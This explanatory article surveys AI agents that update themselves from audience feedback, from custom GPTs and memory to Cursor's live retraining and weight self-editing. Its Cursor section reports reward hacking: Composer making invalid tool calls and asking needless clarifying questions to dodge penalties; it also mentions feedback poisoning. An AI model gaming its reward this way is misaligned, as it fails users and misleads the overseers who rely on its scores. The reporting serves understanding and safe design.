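# AI agents that update themselves from audience interaction and publish without human review

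## What it means for an agent to update itself

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks such as posting to a social media account. Most agents behave much the same from month to month unless somebody changes them. A self-updating agent's own interactions change its later behaviour by leaving behind stored notes, rewritten instructions or, less often, an altered model. Researchers mostly call such agents "self-evolving". Builders and vendors offer them to people who publish for an audience, promising that the agents will improve from the audience's reactions and need little or no supervision.

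*Content Creation on Autopilot*, one builder's account of a publishing system for the Brazilian jiu-jitsu community, illustrates the claim that an agent can update itself. Every couple of hours, the system scans news, forums and event results and ranks the topics it finds. A language model then writes news and satire in the builder's dry voice. Afterwards, the system reads its YouTube and website statistics and re-weights the topics it will look for next. The builder writes that all of this happens "autonomously". Context Studios' *Self-Learning AI Agent System* describes a commercial version, in which corrections, engagement figures and failures feed back into the company's content agent and the agent improves "without anyone touching the code".

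Other products put the agent in direct conversation with fans. *Turn Your Individual AI into an Asset* (2025), a vendor's article for creators, advertises a digital version of a person that answers comments and private messages round the clock and "learns and improves over time". Digiday interviewed several creators whose digital twins chat with followers, one of whom hoped that longer conversations would attract sponsors. The most independent agents are presented as autonomous personalities. In When Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025), the podcast's host introduces Luna, a virtual pop idol with more than 950,000 TikTok followers, as an AI that thinks and acts without outside human help.

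The details are more modest. The jiu-jitsu builder approves or rejects every proposed topic, and hard-coded scripts, not the model, decide what goes out, when and where. The "Individual AI" takes an hour or two to set up and then about 30 minutes of its owner's feedback each week. Luna's replies in the interview mention "some scripted elements" and an inability to start a conversation or task without a human prompt or a trigger event. (A language model's description of its own workings is poor evidence in either direction, but it hardly supports the introduction.)

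Saying that an agent updates itself can combine three separate claims. The first is that it trains itself, meaning that it gets better from its audience. The second is that it maintains itself, meaning that it finds and repairs its own faults and keeps itself current. The third is that nobody needs to review what it does. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, audience statistics steer the jiu-jitsu system, but its builder still vets the topics and spends whole days tinkering with the code.

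An agent can publish without review and never learn from its audience. In 2024 the Chinese platform Weibo offered its top influencers an agent that writes and posts replies from their accounts under an "AI Agent" label. Levitt (2026), in *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*, describes a study of 225 influencers who switched it on. In that study, followers who got an AI reply became more eager to comment on later posts than followers who got no reply. The agent could have that effect without learning anything from those followers.

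The best evidence for self-maintenance comes from a laboratory experiment that involved no audience. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took a copy of a mid-sized open model and wrote random noise over a small block of its weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. The damaged copy could solve almost no maths problems. The researchers told the intact model only that some values in a copy of itself were corrupt. It located the damaged block and wrote new values, which brought the copy up to 33% on maths problems and to 83% of its original accuracy on image tasks. Three smaller models from the same family failed at the task. The repair was genuine, but it fixed a single planted fault, which is a much narrower task than keeping a public account working for a year.

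### Why a conversation does not change the model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as they want. Then they freeze the weights and release it.

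Using the model only reads the weights. The chat software sends the whole conversation so far to the model, which computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. With $\Theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the text that goes in and $y$ for the reply, one can write

$$y \sim \pi_{\Theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

which means that the reply is a draw from probabilities that depend on both $\Theta$ and $x$. A user who types a message changes $x$. Nothing the user types changes $\Theta$. A chatbot can refer back to something from ten minutes ago because the software has sent that earlier text in again. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* puts the rule in four words, "inference is not learning", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the case that surprises people most: telling a model that it did a good job has no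 effect on its weights.

Suppliers make a selling point of keeping a released model's weights fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing model name, and an improved version gets a new name. The software around the model, such as the parts that route requests or screen them for safety, can still change and cause small differences in behaviour. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, explains the appeal in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

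Conversations can also affect a model's weights more slowly, when a company collects them and trains a later model on them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists the conditions for its consumer products, chiefly that the user has agreed or that a safety check has flagged the conversation. A fan's message can therefore change a model this way only after it meets these conditions, enters a data set and is used in a training run.

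In the other half of their experiments, Fan and colleagues had the model edit its own undamaged weights by writing code, without a training run. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), each session began again from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate. The model worked from graded answers to maths problems, which are a much cleaner signal than audience comments.

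### The four parts that can change

An agent has more to it than the model, and everything else in it is easier to alter. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of several hundred papers, write the agent at time $t$ as

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the weights, $M_t$ for memory, $T_t$ for tools and skills, and $W_t$ for the workflow, or scaffold: the program around the model that decides when to call it, with what text and with which tools.

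The weights change through training or, as of November 2026, through direct editing. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, built an assistant that retrains its model while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard for half an hour. Some companies now retrain production models on their users' sessions.

Memory is stored text or data from past interactions. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, ChatGPT can save a user's name, favourite colour or dietary preferences. The app adds these details to the model's input $x$ in a later chat, but the model's parameters $\Theta$ do not change.

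A tool is something the agent can operate, such as a search engine or a posting interface, and a skill is a reusable written procedure. When the MetaClaw assistant fails at a task, a language model reads the record of the failure and writes a rule that takes effect with the next task, such as checking that a file path is correct before reading the file. Nous Research advertises the same ability in *Hermes Agent*, which anyone can install.

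The jiu-jitsu system's schedule for scanning the news is part of its scaffold. An agent that changed its own scan from every two hours to every hour, or gave itself an extra fact-checking step, would be updating its scaffold. The jiu-jitsu system's builder deliberately rules this out ("the scripts are the boss").

Chen and colleagues count an agent as self-updating if its own observations, actions, feedback or records of past work update something reusable, and the update affects its later behaviour. This excludes an agent whose owner rewrites its instructions by hand and a chatbot that looks things up in a fixed set of documents, but it includes a chatbot that adds to its documents as it goes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It also requires the update to come from experience and to last, but adds that the agent must start some of the learning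 itself, so an assistant that merely saves a user's diet on request would probably not qualify. Chen and colleagues' wider definition is more useful for agents with an audience, because a stored note can change what an agent publishes just as retraining its model can.

Gao and colleagues described full self-evolution without human intervention as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". The weight-editing result has since come closer to that goal, but people still chose the task, supplied the graded answers and set the rules of each session.

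### The update loop and one complaint

Chen and colleagues describe the passage from one version of an agent to the next as a loop. In simplified form:

$$A_t \;\rightarrow\; \tau_t \;\rightarrow\; f_t \;\rightarrow\; \Delta_t \;\rightarrow\; \delta_t^{*} \;\rightarrow\; A_{t+1}$$

The agent $A_t$ acts, leaving a record $\tau_t$, and receives feedback $f_t$. An update mechanism turns the record and feedback into a set of candidate updates, $\Delta_t$. A selection rule selects one of them, $\delta_t^{*}$, or none. Applying the result produces the next agent, $A_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats.

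Suppose an agent runs a baking account and posts a recipe for a "nut-free" cake that contains almond flour. The post and the steps that led to it are $\tau_t$. A person could already review the agent's work at this stage, and an editor who read the recipe before it went out would have a fair chance of catching the mistake.

A fan then complains that almond flour is made of nuts, but four hundred other people like the post. What $f_t$ contains depends on what the designer decided to count. A system that counts likes would treat the post as a success, while one that reads replies would not. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate judging model reads the user's reply several times and each time rates the agent's action as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority rating becomes the score. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judging model also condenses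 it into a short hint, which here might be "check flours for nuts". A human moderator could do the same job, and could also mark the complaint as mistaken or malicious.

Next come the candidates, and one complaint can produce quite a few:

- a memory entry that this fan avoids nuts;
- a skill that compares every ingredient with a list of allergens before the words "nut-free" appear;
- a change to the scaffold that holds all allergy-related posts for a person to read;
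- a change to the weights;
- a rule never to mention allergens again, which would also stop the complaints.

To update the weights, Wang and colleagues run the same model with and without the hint in its input, then train it to bring its word probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. After enough training, the model should act as if the hint were always there. With simulated users, the model took about ten sessions to fit a user's preferences. A person could also take part in this step by writing the candidates or removing the silly ones.

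In Chen and colleagues' account, selection depends on both an estimate of how useful the update will be and an authorisation condition, which is the evidence of safety and permission that the update needs before it can take effect. They insist on keeping the two separate, because an update's success in one case is evidence that it is useful but doesn't authorise its use everywhere. The rule against mentioning allergens would score well on usefulness if that were measured by the number of complaints. A test or human approval required during selection is called an update gate.

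Finally, the system commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the update. If it commits the allergen check, the agent will have one more skill when it writes tomorrow's recipe. A person who keeps a log of such changes can still reverse them.

Human review in this loop can cover posts, updates, or both. The jiu-jitsu builder checks topics before publication, but the re-weighting from audience statistics runs automatically. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-made model, which means reviewing updates but not individual answers. If the owner reads every post but never checks the updates, the agent can still drift gradually away from the version that somebody tested. Strict review of updates can still miss errors in individual answers, such as a nut-free cake recipe that includes almond flour.

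### One fan or the whole audience

The candidates in the baking example also differ in how many people they affect. A note that one fan avoids nuts matters only when the agent talks to that fan, but an allergen check changes every later recipe.

*Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant built around this distinction. Each user has a separate memory, which grows as that user talks. A new preference replaces the old one, which stays on record. A request to forget something retires the matching facts, and users can inspect, correct or undo any entry. All users share the code that selects which memories the model reads, so a change to it can help some users and hurt others. In 31% of the failures the team traced, the model already had the information it needed. Another AI system proposes changes to the shared code, and a critic from a different model family rejects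 any that merely exploit the benchmark. The remaining changes must pass a fixed evaluation, and the team tests the result on users whose conversations played no part in the changes. The accepted patches raised accuracy from 54.2% to 60.7% on the questions used during development, without changing the main model's weights.

The distinction between private and shared updates can blur. ChatGPT's memories belong to one account, but according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may use them to improve its models "for everyone" unless the user opts out. Public accounts blur the distinction in another way, because the same account speaks to all its followers. When Luna's software recalls an in-joke with a fan, the update came from that one fan, but anyone may be able to read the reply.

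Updates also differ in timing. In Reglos, memory changes while the user talks and the shared code changes offline. MetaClaw's new skills apply immediately, but retraining has to wait for an idle period and a large enough batch of examples, so it can come days later or longer. OpenClaw-RL trains in the background as users keep talking and swaps in new weights at set moments. Companies such as Anthropic instead release models periodically, and everyone using the same model name has the same weights.

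A model's name is less useful for identifying an agent once the agent's memory, skills and scaffold start to change. An agent can keep the same model for a year while its memory and skills change after every round of negative comments. To work out which version of the agent posted a particular recipe, an investigator would need the weights, memory, list of skills and scaffold as they were at the time of posting.

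## The view that agents can learn by retraining on their users

Companies that serve language models have a detailed record of how people react to the models, because every conversation passes through their servers. Some researchers and developers think an agent should train itself on this record, continuously updating its weights so that it gets better at its work by doing it. One company already retrains a commercial model on user interactions several times a day, and research groups have published methods for doing the same with a personal assistant.

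### Experience that practice cannot supply

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, makes the general case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. According to Patel, the large AI companies build thousands of simulated environments full of tasks that a program can check. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. They hope that working through millions of such tasks will teach a model to solve problems in general.

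Patel doubts that practice can cover enough kinds of work. The task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that a company can run it many times in parallel from the same starting point. Coding qualifies, since a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a program. Ordering something on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. A company could build a replica of the site with considerable effort, but not of an election, a court case or a new business, where the result takes months or years to arrive and no one can rerun events to find out which action made the difference. Running a public account is somewhat similar, because a simulated audience can rate a joke, but only the actual followers can show whether they still enjoy it in its twentieth week.

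Patel argues that for work like this, the most valuable information appears only after release, when people use the model for their own purposes and it makes mistakes that no practice task had provoked. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes into serving users, and complains that this does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares today's models to a "genius grad student who has never been allowed to take an internship".

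Patel also reports the main counter-argument. A model can already learn within a conversation from the text in its input, and developers keep enlarging its context window, the amount of input it can handle. New employees are often said to need six months before they are useful. If six months of work fitted into the context window, the model could learn the job without any change to its weights. Inefficient training would also matter less, because the company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

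Patel gives two reasons for doubting this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him in an interview that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to serve long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. His second reason is that the working data a model keeps for its context grow with every lesson, and a company can't keep expanding them as more users teach the model. Training the lessons into the weights forces the model to compress what it has seen, and Patel thinks compression helps a learner generalise.

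The storage problem is more serious for a company with millions of users than for one creator. A year of useful notes about a baking audience might well fit into a long context window. Also, by Patel's own estimate, models in training learn about a million times less from each example than people do, so even if retraining works on a large company's traffic, a model may learn very little from a creator's few hundred comments.

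### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has enough users to train on their reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the programmers who use it. The work started from a problem much like Patel's. Cursor can build a quite faithful simulation of the computer Composer works on, but simulating the programmer is much harder, and errors in the simulated programmer end up in the model.

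The company therefore uses real people. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, one saved version of the weights, and the editor records what users do with its work.
2. Software collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights in light of the rewards, and adjusts them.
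4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so users may use several versions of Composer in a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because reinforcement learning works best when the model in training is the same one that produced the behaviour being scored. If Cursor scored last week's model and applied the results to today's, it might correct habits that today's model no longer has, and it would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that only large batches show progress.

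The company ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, in which different users received different versions over the same period. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable each figure is. The gains are modest, but they come from paying customers doing their own work, which makes them better evidence that models can be retrained on usage than any result from simulated users.

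The same article reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to open a file. Composer could therefore avoid the bad score it would probably have received on a hard task by making an invalid call, so training made it more likely to produce such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

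The other case involved questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to answer risky requests by asking the user to clarify them. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has a probability $p$ of being good, the expected reward for making it is

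$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

which is below zero whenever $p$ is less than one half. On any request that it would probably get wrong, the model does better by asking a question, whether or not anything about the request is unclear. Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but its actual reward function had a quirk that meant asking never stopped paying. Left alone, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

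Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, since it can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and scores the data. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation reveals the problem. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve the training.

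The argument is a fair description of how a company with a research team gets better at training, but it depends on somebody reading the bug reports. A user who receives a polite but needless question may just answer it without reporting it, and staff spotted that problem by watching a graph. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks arose because it didn't. If an agent had been retraining itself with nobody watching, both faults would probably have kept growing.

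### OpenClaw-RL and the user's next message

Cursor does not disclose the details of its rewards. OpenClaw-RL, a system by Wang and colleagues, is public, so anyone can follow its method down to the individual word. It uses the user's next message to score each action, and it trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it.

Four components run in parallel, without waiting for one another. The user's device runs the assistant and sends each exchange to a server. A serving program answers with the current weights. A judging model turns each new message into a score and sometimes a hint. A training program adjusts the weights. The assistant can therefore answer one message while the judging model is still scoring the previous one and the training program is working on older ones. In the personal-assistant experiments, the system ran on eight graphics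 processors, and the training program updated the weights after every 16 samples.

Nearly every exchange yields a score. "Thanks, looks good" would earn the assistant +1, and a user repeating a request would probably earn it −1. But a single score for a whole response doesn't show which part was wrong. A correction such as "you should have checked the file first" contains more information, so the system also uses hints.

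To train on a hint, the system compares the model with a copy that has the hint in its input. The copy doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the answer that the original model gave and computes, for each token, how probable that token would have been if the model had known the hint. Researchers call this on-policy distillation. In the simplest version that Wang and colleagues describe, the training signal for the token $y_i$ is

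$$A_i = w_{\text{hint}}\left[\log \pi_T(y_i \mid s_i, h) - \log \pi(y_i \mid s_i)\right] + w_{\text{score}}\, r$$

Here $s_i$ is the conversation plus the part of the answer already written, $h$ is the hint, $\pi_T$ gives the copy's probabilities and $\pi$ the original's, and $r$ is the score. Both weights $w$ equal 1 by default. Training makes the token more likely in that position if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

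In the earlier example of the "nut-free" cake, a fan's complaint becomes a score of −1 and the hint "check flours for nuts". If the original model gives "almond" a probability of 0.4 and the copy with the hint gives it 0.1, the difference of the logarithms is about −1.39, and adding the score makes −2.39. If "sugar" has a probability of 0.3 with or without the hint, its difference is zero and its total is −1. The score pushes down the probability of every word in the recipe, and the hint pushes "almond" down further.

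The simple version can evaluate only words that the model wrote. Wang and colleagues' main version compares the four most likely tokens at each position. If the probability of "oat" rose from 0.2 to 0.5 when the copy was given the hint, training would make "oat" more likely even though it never appeared in the recipe. The main version needed an average of 10.3 sessions to fit its users' preferences, compared with 31.0 for a version that used only the written token.

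A bad hint can also make training unstable. If it steers the copy toward a completely different answer, the two sets of probabilities differ too sharply. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints, and the system uses the one that makes the copy's likely words most similar to the original's. It also caps each difference in probability and limits how far one update can move a probability. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the average from about 12.5 sessions to 16.1.

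In the personal-assistant experiments, another language model, Qwen3-32B, played three users, and no real person took part. Each user gave the assistant tasks based on school maths problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!". The opening message of each session never mentioned these preferences, so the assistant's first response showed whether it had learned from earlier sessions. Wang and colleagues counted the assistant as trained once its first response had satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

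They compared their method with its two halves and with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store lessons outside the model. Each figure is the average number of sessions over five trials, so lower is better.

| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
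| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Retraining works quickly in this setting, but for a single user it was about as fast as keeping notes (15.0 sessions against 15.1). For the student alone, it was slower than Mem0, at 19.2 sessions against 13.4. Its advantage appeared when three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three sets of preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. They also point out that, unlike stored notes, lessons in the weights take up no room in the context window.

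The experiments didn't test what retraining does when users want contradictory things from the same post, as some people in a real audience will. The three simulated users' preferences never conflicted. One model can learn both detailed grading and warm comments because they belong to different tasks. Wang and colleagues name two other obstacles to real use. Misleading or malicious corrections could poison the model, and a model trained on personal conversations could hold private information in its weights, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

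### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that keeps retraining can also lose proficiency on old tasks as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting (Behrouz and Mirrokni, *Introducing Nested Learning*, 2025). This happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of examples, without measuring the harm to skills the batch doesn't involve. A baking agent that retrained for months on comments about cakes could become worse at bread, and those comments wouldn't reveal the decline.

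SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them, as The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* explains. If the updated model then does better on a test, the model earns a reward for the notes. When the researchers repeated these updates one after another, performance on earlier tasks fell considerably, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025). The researchers concluded that self-modification can overwrite valuable knowledge unless the system has an explicit way of retaining it.

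One common response is to change less of the model. A low-rank adapter leaves a large table of weights $W$ frozen and trains two much smaller tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

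But adapters don't prevent forgetting. SEAL trains through them, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) says that repeated updates of this kind often end in catastrophic forgetting. While an adapter is switched on, the model computes with $W'$, so its answers on old tasks can change even though $W$ hasn't. If the same adapter is trained on one lesson after another, later lessons change the same few numbers that store the earlier ones. If the developer merges each finished adapter into $W$ and starts a new one, $W$ itself changes.

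Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose giving each new body of knowledge its own space. Their model alternates between waking periods, when it takes in new material, and sleep, when it takes in little or nothing and reorganises what it has. Some blocks of its weights update often and others rarely. The fast blocks learn recent material but soon lose it, so during sleep the model copies that material into a slower block.

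To copy recent material from the fast block to the slower one, the system first calculates the fast block's next update, which would erase some of that material, but doesn't apply it yet. It adds a small low-rank module to the slower block and trains it until the model with the pending update behaves like the model without it. All older weights stay frozen meanwhile, so the training can't overwrite them. The system then applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary modules for reuse.

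In a further stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model generates its own practice material. A randomly chosen module also contributes, so that unrelated pieces of knowledge mix. The system picks the most promising samples and a few random ones, trains separate copies of the model on them, and rewards the model for samples that improved a copy.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google presented the method in a post on 27 October 2026. In one experiment, a model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages. It forgot the earlier languages with ordinary retraining, but forgot almost nothing with the method's "sleep" phase. In another test, Behrouz and colleagues introduced new categories of text in stages. Their method classified the texts more accurately than all the methods they compared it with, including one designed to protect the weights that old tasks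 depend on.

These are good results on forgetting, but they are little evidence about learning from an audience. Search Engine Journal notes that the models received new facts as documents rather than conversations with users, that the experiments used fairly small open models, and that Google did not report how much computing a sleep phase requires. People also set the training rules. The method needs extra capacity as well, so Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare parameters into the model from the start and unlocking them as needed. This postpones the capacity problem until the spare parameters run out.

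Search Engine Journal points out that a false fact is easy to correct while it is in the fast memory. Once sleep has moved it into the slower weights, researchers don't yet have a reliable way to remove it without damaging the rest of what the agent knows. This would matter a good deal to a public agent. If a fan persuaded the baking agent that almond flour contains no nuts, its owner would want to correct the error before the agent slept.

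### Editing the weights directly

In November 2026 two groups published ways to change a model's weights without a training run. One group, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and two colleagues at MIT, had one model edit another. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report whose title means "Like gene editing for neural networks", says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of room. Astra traced the fault to two layers and changed 131,072 of roughly 800 million weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

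The edit stopped the model from repeating itself but taught it no new mathematics. The group saw no meaningful improvement when they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single source that an edit could fix.

Fan and colleagues had a larger model, with 27 billion weights, edit itself, and much of its 6.6-point gain on new maths problems also seems to come from learning to stop. In one session the model noted that about 80% of its answers were hitting the length limit, although 96% of the answers it finished were correct. On one problem it had repeated the same sentence 549 times. One of its early edits compared its internal activity on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, found the direction $u$ in which they differed, and weakened that direction by 5% in two tables of weights:

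$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

That edit gained 1.1 points. The best edit, which was even simpler, raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. After that, fewer answers reached the length limit before they were finished.

The successful model differed from the unsuccessful ones in testing its changes. It ran its edited and unedited versions on the same problems, dropped the changes that made things worse, and withdrew from five of the eight sessions without submitting anything. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion weights, added random noise to itself and submitted the result anyway, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

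Fan and colleagues expect stronger models to be better at this, and hope that deployed models will one day keep improving wherever they fail. In the eight sessions, they could check each edit against graded maths problems held in reserve, but comments under a post provide no such check. Fan and colleagues want a self-made model to be evaluated for safety as well as task performance before a person approves it. The Rio Times notes that their own experiments measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not safety.

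### What people still design, run and approve

People decide what counts as an improvement in all these systems, although software makes the adjustments. Cursor's staff wrote Composer's reward and had to repair it at least twice. Wang and colleagues decided what the judge should look for and how much weight to give its scores and hints. Behrouz and colleagues set the schedule for sleep and the measure of success for dreams. Fan and colleagues supplied the graded answers, switched off the ordinary training tools, and allowed the model 20 test runs per session.

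The systems differ more in what happens before new weights reach users. Cursor tests every checkpoint, though Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether a person or a program makes the final decision to deploy. OpenClaw-RL's main protections are the limits built into the training calculation, and Wang and colleagues say that real deployment would need stronger filtering of bad feedback. Fan and colleagues' rule is the strictest and would be hard to follow at Cursor's pace. With a checkpoint every five hours, a reviewer would have to approve four or five models a day, which leaves time to read test scores but not to explore how each new version behaves.

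Retraining an agent on fans' comments would require someone to choose the reward, watch for reward hacks, maintain tests that include the old skills, and decide when to go back to an earlier checkpoint. A creator would have to do most of this alone. Cursor employs researchers to do this work, and they still discovered both reward hacks only after training had begun to produce them.

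## The view that most such agents only rewrite text around a fixed model

Cursor can retrain its model several times a day because it controls the weights and employs people who know how to adjust them. Someone who builds an agent for a baking account usually has neither advantage. They write instructions for another company's model, attach some files and perhaps add a store of notes. On a sceptical view, "self-training" is the wrong name for what such an agent does, because training changes a model's weights and this agent's weights stay as the vendor left them. Anything the agent seems to learn is text that a person or a program has put in the model's input, and it is lost when that text is left out.

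The name matters because it misleads owners. An owner who believes that an agent has trained itself will expect it to apply a lesson in every conversation and to change only when someone teaches it something else. Both expectations are wrong for OpenAI's custom GPTs, probably the best-known kind of custom agent.

### Custom GPTs as a test

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for a particular purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder can give it instructions, reference files, suggested opening questions, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. The model's input therefore has two main parts, the builder's material $g$ and the current conversation $c$:

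$$y \sim \pi_{\Theta}(\cdot \mid g, c)$$

The builder can change $g$, and OpenAI can change the weights, $\Theta$. A user can change only $c$, which has no effect on later conversations because GPTs don't use saved memory or previous conversations.

Suppose the baking account's owner has built a GPT that answers recipe questions. When a fan points out that almond flour is made of nuts, the GPT corrects the recipe and avoids almonds for the rest of the chat. The next fan who asks for a nut-free cake can still get almond flour, because corrections don't change $g$ or $\Theta$, however many fans make them. The first fan might reasonably think that the GPT has learned something, and the owner won't find out about the mistake from the GPT, since builders cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs.

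A correction can reach the weights by one indirect route, since OpenAI may train its models on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't use conversations from business and education plans. Such training would change a later general-purpose model rather than the baker's GPT in particular, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the fan's remark had made a difference.

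Builders have run into this. In *CustomGPT "Learning" over time*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person asks whether a custom GPT learns from use and feedback or knows everything it will ever know once its files are in place. Another user answers that it doesn't learn, however often people use it. A third, who has built a personal-trainer GPT, wants to save every session to a spreadsheet and have the GPT consult it.

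The replies suggest two workarounds that give a custom GPT something like a memory. The owner of a private GPT can upload a document of preferences for it to search, or a builder can design, host and maintain a program outside ChatGPT that stores notes and returns them to the GPT. Both work only when the model searches the document or calls the program, so a stored lesson may never reach it.

### Model swaps and the end of custom GPTs

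When OpenAI withdraws the model behind a custom GPT, it automatically moves the GPT to a similar current one, so a GPT can change even if it learns nothing. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes a recent case, in which GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but business and education customers could keep it inside custom GPTs until 3 April. GPTs on the retired models then moved to the closest equivalent among GPT-5.3 Instant and the GPT-5.4 models, with their builders' instructions unchanged.

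Users notice such changes. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o after an earlier withdrawal because some subscribers preferred it and wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation. Users made similar complaints when the company announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* quotes one user who called it "the last great writing model". These complaints suggest that replacing a model can change an account's voice even when its owner has done nothing. They don't show that the newer models write worse, because they come from the people who mind most.

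A model swap can also affect how a GPT uses its tools. Another forum thread, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*, describes a GPT that stopped carrying information from an outside service into the user's next turn. The user who reported it could reproduce the fault after the GPT-5.6 rollout. One user's report can't establish the cause, but when a GPT gets better or worse over a year, its builder should consider whether OpenAI changed the model before crediting or blaming the audience.

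According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), when OpenAI retires a model, developers who pay to use it in their own software get an error, with no automatic replacement. Versions that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the developer's own examples, stop working on the same day as the underlying model, and any lessons stored only in their weights are lost. Written instructions can be reused with a new model, although it may follow them differently.

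OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs. The standard date is 11 December 2026, but workspaces with an approved deferral or under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 28 February 2027. The replacement is the plugin, a package of written instructions (called skills), reference files and connected apps that ChatGPT can use within an ordinary conversation.

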